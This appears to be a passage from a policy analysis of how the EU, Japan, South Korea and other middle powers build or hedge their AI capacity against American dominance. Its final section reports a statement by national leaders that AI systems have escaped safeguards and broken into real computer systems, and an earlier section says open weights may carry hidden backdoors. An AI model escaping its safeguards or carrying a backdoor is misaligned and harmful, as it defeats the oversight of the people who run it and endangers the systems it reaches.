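A government that cannot count on access to American models may try to build its own. The EU plans to help pay for very large data centres, Japan is funding a company that will develop AI for robots, and South Korea is running a contest to choose a national model.

These programmes count as internal balancing only if their purpose is to check a stronger power. Governments also subsidise AI to promote growth or to have a fallback if a foreign supplier cuts them off. The same data centre could serve any of these purposes, so evidence of purpose has to come from what officials say and the rules they attach to the money.

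### Growth, resilience or independence

The EU gives all of these reasons. EuroHPC, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is organising the tender for the data centres, which the EU calls AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) name "competitiveness and sovereignty" as the goal, and define sovereignty as the ability to master key technologies and keep control of the sites. Operators must keep data beyond the reach of foreign courts, security agencies and export restrictions, and European owners must control the organisation that leads each site. American law is the obvious concern because American companies run most of Europe's commercial cloud services, though the document does not single out the United States.

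Japan's main aim is growth, and security comes second. Its economy ministry wants companies to develop "physical AI", which lets robots and other machines operate on their own, and to catch up with the United States and China, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. Mynavi News' *国産マルチモーダル基盤モデル開発へ ソフトバンクやソニーなど44社がNoetraに出資* (2026) quotes the president of the electronics company NEC, who said a Japanese model would give the country more options and so mattered for economic security.

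South Korea comes closest to seeking independence. A ministry official quoted in The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* called the programme critical to ensuring that "Korea can stand on its own in the global AI race". But the rules favour independence from every other country. The ministry dropped one favourite, Naver Cloud, because it had built on a foreign model, in this case a Chinese one.

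None of the three governments says it wants to limit American power. Washington does have less leverage over a country that can manage without American models, just as Galileo reduced American leverage in satellite navigation, so insurance is hard to distinguish from balancing. Judged by their stated aims, though, these programmes are mostly industrial policy combined with insurance.

### From 200 billion euros to one billion

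In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI. Private companies and investors pledged about 150 billion of that, and the total included a 20-billion-euro fund for gigafactories. The Commission expected four or five site proposals and received 77, as the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, recalled in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

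The tender opened on 30 July 2026, although EuroHPC JU had planned it for as early as February. It offers up to 10 billion euros from EU and national budgets for up to seven sites, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least 20 billion. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the public support is half what was planned. That may overstate the cut, because the Commission had meant the original fund to attract private money too.

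Four of the sites would each need at least 75,000 advanced chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, and the other three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that the tender uses as its benchmark, has about 24,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the programme would more than double the EU's AI computing power.

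Only a small part of the public money is certain. According to the Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU could give each smaller project up to 100 million euros in a first phase and 400 million in a second, and each larger one up to 200 million and 800 million. Across seven projects, that comes to 1 billion euros for the first phase and 4 billion for the second. Member states are supposed to match both sums, bringing the total to 10 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the only firm EU commitment is about 1 billion, and that the rest depends on a long-term budget that governments had not agreed.

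By late November 2026, EuroHPC had awarded nothing. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but in October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 3 December after no bids had arrived. The lack of bids may mean little, since bidders usually wait until the last days. EuroHPC then gave the smaller projects until 4 February 2027 but kept the 3 December deadline for the larger ones.

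The EU and 18 member states will pay by buying computing time, so they are unlikely to spend much before there are machines to rent. But the EU already funds 19 smaller AI factories, some of which are running.

### Budgets, sites and power

The second phase needs money from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. All 27 governments have to approve that budget, and the European Parliament has to consent. A government with no interest in AI can therefore hold up the gigafactories to win more for its farmers or pay less itself. If governments miss the deadline, the spending limits for 2027 carry over, which would let existing programmes continue but leave little room for a large new one.

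Raising new revenue is harder still, because every member state has to ratify a new source under its own constitution, usually through a vote in parliament. The Commission proposed several new sources in July 2025, including a levy on large companies. The last ratification took from December 2020 to the end of May 2021, even though governments were in a hurry to pay for recovery from the pandemic. Governments could raise their ordinary contributions instead, but the countries that contribute most tend to resist.

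Those difficulties are mostly still to come, and ordinary national budget procedures have caused the delay so far. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the February deadline gives member states time to complete those procedures and commit funds. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said national parliaments have to take decisions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

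Governments also compete over where the sites go and which companies run them. Spain's government has formed a consortium with Catalonia, Banco Santander, Telefónica and others, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, while Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a rival plan by Nokia, Telia and three other companies for linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Romania has not signed the joint purchasing agreement, but in November it was choosing between two offers to build its own gigafactory (Capital, *România are două oferte pentru construirea unui AI Gigafactory*, 2026). Germany also wants at least one site.

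The competition has brought in private partners and pushed some bidders to combine. But it also tends to spread chips across the continent, while the largest training runs work best with chips close together. The tender partly limits this by requiring any bid that covers several countries to include at least one full-sized site.

Bidders also have to show that they have enough power. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networks and cooling can roughly double that, so a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts, though newer chips do the same work with less. Grid connections and permits can take years in Europe's busiest data-centre markets, and in Dublin the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres for a time. The Commission wants sites running within 18 months of signing a contract, which favours bidders that have already started, such as České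 Radiokomunikace, whose data centre near Prague will open whether or not it wins.

Almost all the chips will come from American designers. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders could get hardware. Even the Czech bidders, who advertise their European partners, would use Nvidia servers assembled in Pardubice, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. This dependence is less dangerous than relying on a model that runs in America, but an export ban between the two phases would stop the expansion.

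In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) finds that American private investors are also reshaping AI infrastructure in EU member states, and warns that their choices may limit who gets access. She considers European wariness of depending on the United States a legitimate response to an unequal relationship.

The French company Mistral shows what a European developer can achieve under these conditions. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised 1.7 billion euros, including 1.3 billion from ASML. It has released many open-weight models, which customers can run without its continuing permission.

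However, Mistral trains on Nvidia chips, Nvidia is one of its shareholders, and Microsoft sells Mistral's models through its cloud. Mistral is also a French national champion. Emmanuel Macron, France's president, has urged people to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Other governments that are backing their own companies for a gigafactory may not want to build their AI policy around a French company.

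### Whether governments see what is coming

A simpler explanation for Europe's slow start is that its leaders did not think AI was advancing quickly. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND study, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concluded from AI trends and expert judgment that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, though they stressed the uncertainty. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful mental work.

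They then assessed Europe's preparedness and found that it had too little awareness of progress at the frontier, lagged on key measures of competitiveness, and held only limited leverage in the AI supply chain. EU and national strategies were fragmented. The lag is clear in computing power. The United States and China had about nine-tenths of the combined performance of the AI supercomputers on the 2025 list, while the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and all other countries shared the remaining tenth.

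The study's main recommendation is a report on preparedness, written within about six months by someone with high political standing and presented to the EU's heads of government. Since a report would not itself give Europe more chips, the recommendation makes sense only if ignorance is one of the main reasons for Europe's weak response.

Leicht's June 2025 essay in *AI & Geopolitics*, *The Awareness Gap*, had made a similar diagnosis, arguing that middle powers underestimate the pace of AI progress and that global volatility could follow. Because data centres take a long time to build, a government that expects slow progress could order one sized for today's models and discover when it opens that it needed one several times larger.

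If ignorance is the problem, a shock should change policy. The first Mythos model and the June suspension were both shocks, and South Korea responded to the first. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the South Korean government acknowledged that the AI landscape had changed dramatically, particularly after Mythos appeared. The government now plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) programme for frontier models in March 2027. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI "could become far wider than it is today".

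The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon rejected that explanation, replying that American and Chinese AI had been advancing all along. "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote, as quoted by Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. His criticism helps Leicht's case because it implies that officials had failed to notice those advances.

The evidence from Europe is weaker. European governments asked for access to Mythos, which suggests that they took it seriously. But the gigafactory plan dates from 2025, the EU had amended the underlying regulation by January 2026, and the deadlines kept slipping after the suspension. In July, Virkkunen called large-scale computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe" (ITPro, *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*). By November she was explaining why member states needed more time to find the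 money, a delay the Commission would have faced even if it had been better informed.

Japan's economy ministry announced its choice of company on 30 June, the day Washington lifted its controls. The 18-day suspension probably had little influence on the choice, because a ministry is unlikely to have designed and completed such a large selection in that time.

### Noetra and the Korean contest

Japan chose Noetra, a company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The ministry plans to give Noetra and other participants about 390 billion yen in fiscal 2026 and about 1 trillion yen over five years. *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (Stan, 2026) puts the project at $6 billion.

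NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) lists 44 investors and a schedule spanning several years. Noetra will begin on existing computers in Japan. It plans to start building its own system, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, in April 2027 and to switch it on in June 2028. Each Rubin chip is several times as powerful as an H100, so the system could be roughly as large as one European gigafactory. Noetra will first develop a model for language and reasoning. It wants one that also handles images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that handles physical space well enough for use in robots by fiscal 2030.

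South Korea instead launched a contest in June 2025 to build a domestic model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, and it selected five teams. In January 2026 the government dropped two teams rather than the planned one. One of the two, Naver Cloud, had passed the technical test but had used part of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển*.

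The ministry then offered the losing firms a second chance, but Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). In August the ministry also eliminated the startup Motif Technologies, despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). Excluding capable developers is a serious loss for a country that has few of them. The ban on foreign components also made the performance target harder to reach.

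The surviving teams have produced working models. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that SK Telecom's model grew from 519 billion parameters to 688 billion and that its average score on 14 benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points. But this gain over the team's own earlier model does not show that the gap with the leaders has narrowed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told The Korea Times that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", which is a problem for any target set as a share of the best model's performance. Another academic doubted that anyone would use the national model if the new frontier programme succeeded.

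| | EU gigafactories | Japan's Noetra | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Up to 10 billion euros announced; about 1 billion of EU money firm | About 1 trillion yen over five years, with 390 billion in the first | 4.7 trillion won for the frontier programme, besides support for the contest |
| Speed | Announced in February 2025; bidding still open in late November 2026 | Selected in June 2026; main computer due in June 2028 | Launched in June 2025; two finalists due in February 2027 |
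| Results | No awards | Company formed and development started | Several domestic models, below the frontier |
| Remaining dependence | American chips, and partly American capital | Nvidia chips | Nvidia chips |

South Korea's frontier programme comes to about $67 per person and Noetra's support to about $49. The EU's comes to about 22 euros, even if all 10 billion euros arrive. The comparison is rough because the programmes cover different periods and the EU figure leaves out what member states spend on their own.

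### What domestic politics explains

Schweller meant his variables to explain why states fail to balance against a dangerous aggressor. The United States is not a dangerous aggressor in this case, so the variables cannot show that any state is underbalancing. They can still help explain why some governments build AI capacity faster than others. The ratings below are judgments based on recent political history, not measurements.

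| Variable | EU | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Agreement that Europe needs more computing power, disagreement over dependence on the United States | High on AI for industry | High on the goal, low on the method |
| Elite cohesion | Low, with 27 governments promoting their own sites and companies | Fairly high, after a large election victory in February 2026 | Low, after martial law and a president's removal |
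| Social cohesion | Varies by country, with little visible effect | High, with little visible effect | Medium, with little visible effect |
| Regime vulnerability | High in some countries, including France | Low | Low since the 2025 election |

South Korea fits the theory poorly. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and the constitutional court removed him the following April. His successor took office in June 2025, the month the AI project began. Bitter factional conflict did not prevent an early start, apparently because the factions largely agreed on the goal, which seems to have mattered more than cohesion. Han, who once led Yoon's party, attacked the government for having a poor strategy, not for spending on AI.

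The EU fits the theory better, especially the theory's claims about extracting resources. France lost two governments to parliamentary votes within nine months in 2024 and 2025, and a weak government finds it hard to promise money for computers that will start running under a later one. But the EU would be slow even if every member government were united and secure, because its rules let one government block the budget and one national parliament block new revenue. Schweller's variables describe conditions inside a state, so they leave unexplained much of Europe's problem, which comes from relations between states.

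Scale limits Japan and South Korea more than political division does. Japan has a secure government and broad agreement among its companies, yet its five-year programme costs less than 1 per cent of what four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. No improvement in Japanese politics would close that gap. Division matters more in the EU, whose economy is large enough to pay for a serious attempt to build frontier AI if it pooled its resources. Even so, the full 30 billion euros for gigafactories is only about a twentieth of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026.

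Dependence on the American alliance explains the programmes' aims better than it explains their size. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection against China and North Korea, and most EU members rely on it against Russia, so all of them have reason to avoid anything that looks hostile to Washington. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory in advanced AI chips. Seoul could use this to put pressure on Washington if it wanted to check American power, but it is spending its money on Nvidia hardware instead.

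If the United States guaranteed access to the best models, other governments' responses would help show why they are building their own. A government that wanted only insurance against losing access could cancel its frontier programme, while one that wanted growth or independence would still have reason to continue.

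## Using both American and Chinese AI: Singapore, India, the Gulf states and Kazakhstan

Few countries can afford a programme to build AI models even on South Korea's scale. A government with less money or fewer engineers can still protect itself by using both American and Chinese AI, so that it has one supplier left if it loses the other. As with Malaysia's railways and naval exercises, it is often hard to tell whether a government doing this is hedging or just buying whatever is good and cheap.

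### What a hedge in AI requires

A government hedges by having a spare supplier for the same component, not just by buying its AI models, cloud services and chips from different countries. Suppose a tax office runs a chatbot that uses a Chinese model, under a licence the developer can withdraw, on American cloud servers. The chatbot needs both, so either supplier can stop it. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chatbot stops in 36 per cent of years. If the office instead had two complete systems, each able to do the work alone and each with an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, both would fail in only 4 per cent of years.

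Switching also has to be practical. Software written for one company's model often depends on that company's interface and file formats, and on staff who have learned its quirks. Engineers call a workload portable if they can move it to another provider without rebuilding it. The tax office would keep its chatbot portable by storing its data in open formats, regularly testing a second model on the same questions, and arranging in advance where that model would run. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends portable workloads, stocks of chips and a wider range of suppliers as protection against foreign pressure.

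A hedging state may also put off committing to either side's rules, because writing one power's standards into law makes it hard to change sides later. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally obliged developers to evaluate their models. These findings are consistent with delay but are weak evidence of hedging, because governments may instead lack the expertise to write binding rules or worry about driving investors away.

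### Four options and three swing states

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives countries without frontier AI four options:

- Specialise in something the AI powers need, as the Netherlands has with ASML's chipmaking machines. This takes large investments and a good guess about future demand, and a foreign buyer may take over the company, as Google did with Britain's DeepMind in 2014.
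- Align with one power in exchange for access, which is quick and relatively cheap but leaves the country exposed if that power's priorities change.
- Share sovereignty by pooling money and bargaining power with other countries, which requires them to trust one another.
- Hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity. This takes skilled staff to make the systems work together, and it may make every supplier's government suspicious.

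Chatham House recommends hedging for countries with strong technical skills and no immediate threat to their survival, such as Singapore and Japan. But its description of Japan includes American chips and cloud services, Japanese companies and Japanese-language models, and nothing Chinese. Japan is using domestic suppliers to insure itself against American ones, which is different from keeping useful ties with both powers, though it may do a little of that too. A Kyoto professor quoted in the Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026) says Japan will not reject cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses.

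Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about what countries between the two powers can achieve. Tran calls some of them "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technology and diplomatic freedom to matter to both sides but not enough power to impose rules. Tran argues that governments have to rely on audits and certificates because nobody can fully explain how large AI models reach their answers, and that a country both sides trust can gain influence by providing them.

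Tran's three cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea delays and hedges. Singapore practises "selective alignment", working with different partners on different tasks. India practises "normative intermediation", which means changing what other governments think AI rules are for. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, for example, India moved the discussion from security and precaution towards economic development.

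The South Korean case has the most to do with supply. South Korea depends on the United States for defence, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. After Washington restricted chipmaking equipment for China in 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix obtained exemptions for their Chinese factories. Tran likens these exemptions to financial options because they let the companies postpone investments they could not reverse. Washington revoked the exemptions in August 2025 and later replaced them with annual approvals, so South Korea's ability to hedge now depends on American permission each year.

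Tran used process tracing, which means following the sequence of decisions in each case to see what produced the outcome. He or she borrows ideas from network theory but does not measure any country's position in a network. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start, that the strategies can overlap, and that governments may not have chosen them deliberately. The study also omits the United Arab Emirates. More seriously, it includes no country that tried to be a swing state and failed, so it cannot show how often the approach works. It also explains influence over rules better than access to technology. For example, Singapore's auditing standards may be widely respected, but they would not restore access to a model that Washington had ordered a company to withdraw.

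### Chinese open-weight models and how far behind they are

A fallback is useful only if the country can afford it and run it without the leader's permission. Chinese open-weight models largely meet both conditions. Their developers cannot switch off copies that users have already downloaded, and the models can be much cheaper than American ones. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two V4 models under a licence that allows almost any use. They cost about a seventh as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank. By then Chinese models processed over 45 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, up from under 2 per cent in October 2024. Their share among banks and government departments, which change suppliers less easily, is probably much lower.

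Estimates of the lag measure different things. According to ORF Middle East, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested V4 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, which would make V4 in April 2026 roughly as capable as the best American models of August 2025. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, based on how long Chinese developers took to match each new American high score on an index that combines many tests. The September scores from Artificial Analysis show a performance gap on one date, which cannot be converted directly into months.

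How much an eight-month lag matters depends on the work. A tax office can answer routine questions with last year's model, but a bank may be in trouble if its attackers have a newer one. ORF Middle East argues that open-weight models only need to be good enough for most business tasks, and that Chinese ones already are. Anthropic's tests with a Chinese model after the June suspension suggested that the gap may sometimes be small even in security work.

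A country that downloads a model still depends on others for the advanced chips or rented servers needed to run it. These come mostly from American companies, and the US government can block access to both. Huawei also makes AI chips, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using the most advanced of them could break American export rules.

Downloaded weights also don't update, so to keep up, the user needs China to continue publishing new ones, which it might not do. Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, relaying a Reuters report, says Beijing has been considering restricting overseas access to some advanced models. In April 2026 China also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. Users also can't tell from the weights what data the developer used or how it trained the model, so they cannot rule out hidden biases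 or backdoors.

As ORF Middle East concludes, buyers are choosing between two kinds of dependence. Relying on a model that an American company runs itself is more dangerous, because the company can withdraw it within minutes. A downloaded Chinese model becomes outdated over months or years, which gives its users time to find another.

### Singapore, India and the Gulf

Singapore is the clearest hedger of the four. American companies run large data centres there, and in November 2026 the government signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. The Standard reports that days later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met Chinese leaders and spoke of practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. The state-funded programme AI Singapore has built versions of its Southeast Asian language model on open-weight models from Google, Meta and, since late 2025, the Chinese company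 Alibaba.

Officials in Singapore have also discussed the risk of being cut off. In May 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Anthropic's Mythos, and warned against assuming that Singapore would always get early access to frontier models. This suggests that the government is thinking about how to insure against losing access, as well as about price.

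India leans further towards the United States. It signed the San Francisco Declaration too, and it has distrusted Chinese technology since a deadly border clash in 2020, after which it banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. Even so, in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers, which would let Indians use them without sending their data to China. At about the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. India hedges mainly with open-weight models and models of its own, and relies on Chinese companies as little as possible.

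Chatham House uses the Emirates as its example of alignment. They were the first foreign partner in Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI, and gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for American models and investment. Their main AI company, G42, had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But in September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. Its successor used a base model the university had trained itself. Chinese weights helped a partner of the United States develop its own models, and Washington does not seem to have objected.

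Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. In September 2026 it also launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, according to the Associated Press. Washington controls access to the chips, which are harder to replace than the model. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for Humain and G42, if they met security and reporting requirements.

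The table shows what each country could fall back on.

| Country | If American companies withdrew their models | If Washington also stopped chip exports | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Regional models built partly on Chinese weights | Little room to grow, and rented American servers at risk | Hedging, with closer ties to the United States |
| India | Open weights on Indian servers, and domestic models | Existing chips only | Leaning towards the United States, with a partial hedge |
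| United Arab Emirates | Emirati models and open weights | Planned data centres in doubt | Alignment, with a domestic fallback |
| Saudi Arabia | A platform based on a Chinese model | Existing chips only | Hedging on models, alignment on chips |

None of the four has a good way to cope with losing access to chips. Their hedges would help in an episode like the June suspension, which affected only models, but much less in a full embargo.

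### Kazakhstan joins both groups

Kazakhstan has hedged more visibly than Singapore, India or the Gulf states. On 25 June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. On 16 July it was one of 29 governments that signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

WAICO is an intergovernmental body whose stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance in AI (Outlook India, *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*). Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among its founders. Membership has grown since, though counts differ. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) put it at 38 in August, while The Standard counted 37 in November, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Singapore has said it is considering joining.

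Kazakhstan wants technology from both powers and a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Both powers have reasons to court Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that the country mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of what American civilian reactor operators received that year. The government has signed a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

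Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks, which seems a deliberate attempt to balance one against the other and fits its long-standing "multi-vector" policy of working with competing powers. But so far it has hedged mainly in its diplomacy, because neither membership guarantees it a supply of AI technology. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and WAICO offers a voice in setting standards rather than a promise of chips or models.

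### The draft letter

The US government has noticed this hedging. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries and regions that had signed an American statement on AI cooperation in June, a wider group than Pax Silica's members. In the draft, the department wrote that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment, and that countries could not combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The department urged them to "choose deliberately".

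The draft letter had no date, and Reuters could not establish when or whether the department would send it. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents", but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The draft does not mention China, and Brookings warns that the wording is broad enough to cover middle powers' joint projects that have nothing to do with China.

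By October the State Department was making a similar point in public, telling the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. This wording is looser than the draft's, because a WAICO member could argue that it was not substantively engaged. In November The Standard still listed Kazakhstan in both groups, and there was no public sign that Washington had sent the letter or punished anyone under it. Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco Declaration proves little, because most other Pax Silica members did not sign it either.

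Whether Washington will tolerate hedging depends partly on what it wants from AI. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, expected that if the United States and China both mainly wanted revenue, countries with something to sell could deal with both. If both restricted their best models for security reasons, other countries would have to choose a patron. He thought countries would find it hardest if the United States restricted its models while China spread cheap ones, because a country that chose the cheap ones might later need the best. The events of 2026 are closest to the last case, although American companies still sell most of their models abroad.

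### What a second supplier is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when hedging is worthwhile. Suppose the leader's AI is worth 100 a year to a country, and the chance of losing access in any year is 20 per cent. A country with no fallback gets nothing in the years it loses access, so it averages 80 a year.

Keeping a second supplier ready lowers the country's payoff by 5 every year, but the country needs it only in the one year in five when the leader cuts it off. If the fallback is worth V in such a year, it adds 0.2 × V to the average payoff, so it is worth keeping only if 0.2 × V is more than 5, which means V must be more than 25. With a fallback worth 50, the average is 80 + 10 − 5 = 85, compared with 80 from relying on the leader alone.

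The leader could punish hedgers by making a cut-off more likely for them. A hedging country with a cut-off risk of p would then average 100 × (1 − p) + 50 × p − 5, or 95 − 50p, while a loyal customer would still get 80. Hedging is therefore better than loyalty only if p is below 30 per cent, and at 30 per cent the two are equal. If the leader raised the risk to 40 per cent, the hedger would average 75, less than if it had stayed loyal.

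The amount of punishment a country can absorb depends heavily on how good its fallback is.

| Value of the fallback | Average if the risk stays at 20 per cent | Highest risk at which hedging breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80 | 20 per cent |
| 50 | 85 | 30 per cent |
| 80 | 91 | 75 per cent |

This is why it matters so much to Washington's bargaining position how far Chinese open-weight models lag behind American ones. If the gap is small, the threat of a cut-off will deter few states from hedging.

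Averages also understate the case for a second supplier. In a year without the leader's AI, a country with a fallback worth 50 still has 45 after paying for it, while a country without one has nothing. A government that cannot let hospitals or tax collection stop might keep the fallback even if the risk rose somewhat above 30 per cent.

However, this calculation holds only if the fallback works whenever the leader withdraws. A fallback that runs on the leader's chips, as Saudi Arabia's Chinese model does, may not. If half of all cut-offs also disable those chips, the fallback helps in only one year in ten and must be worth more than 50 to justify keeping it.

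The leader also can't punish states for hedging unless it knows they are doing it. A ministry can download a Chinese model and test it on its own servers without telling anyone, but joining WAICO requires publicly signing a treaty. Kazakhstan has taken this more visible step, even though it adds less to the country's supply of AI than using a Chinese model would.

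## Plans for a joint counterweight to an AI leader

A country that keeps a Chinese model in reserve still needs chips that Washington can withhold, and very few governments could replace those chips or build a frontier model alone. Several governments have talked about acting together since January 2026, but so far they have pooled very little money, and the texts they have signed are mostly about safety.

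### From Davos to Paris

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, three days after Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. He argued that a middle power that negotiates alone with a dominant power does so "from weakness", because such countries end up competing to be the most accommodating (Global News, *Read the full transcript of Carney’s speech to World Economic Forum*). He added that middle powers could share the cost of becoming more independent, which would be cheaper than each doing it alone.

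Carney devoted one sentence of the speech to AI, saying that Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. He also announced a new strategic partnership with China, so his policy at that point looked more like hedging than balancing.

Canada's AI strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney presented in June, proposes that democracies pool research, talent, computing power and government purchasing to create "a credible alternative to the dominant market actors", according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). Carney complained that Canada lacked the leverage to push back against foreign companies. No other government has come as close to announcing that it wants to balance, although he was targeting the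 companies at least as much as the American state.

The best-known joint statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), seeks common controls on AI rather than a counterweight to a leader. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published it on 21 September, in an effort led by Norway and Finland. The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

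The statement is mainly about safety. The signatories argue that AI systems have recently escaped safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and that progress may outrun governments' ability to manage the risks. They also say that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and that every region needs the expertise to evaluate models. But they don't ask for guaranteed access to American models, offer to pool any computing power, or mention the United States. If the proposed institution ever had inspectors, it could limit what an AI leader does, but Washington would have to let them in.

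The list of signatories supports the same conclusion. It includes the United Arab Emirates, which has tied its AI plans to American companies, and Kazakhstan, which belongs to both the American and the Chinese AI groups. Neither would be an obvious member of a coalition against the United States. Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) came out, and South Korea is not on the list either. These five are among the middle powers with the most AI capacity of their own.

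Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because AI risks cross borders and so need international safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that they could already use existing laws to hold those companies liable. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the statement "just a call to action", though possibly a sign that middle powers are building the networks they need.

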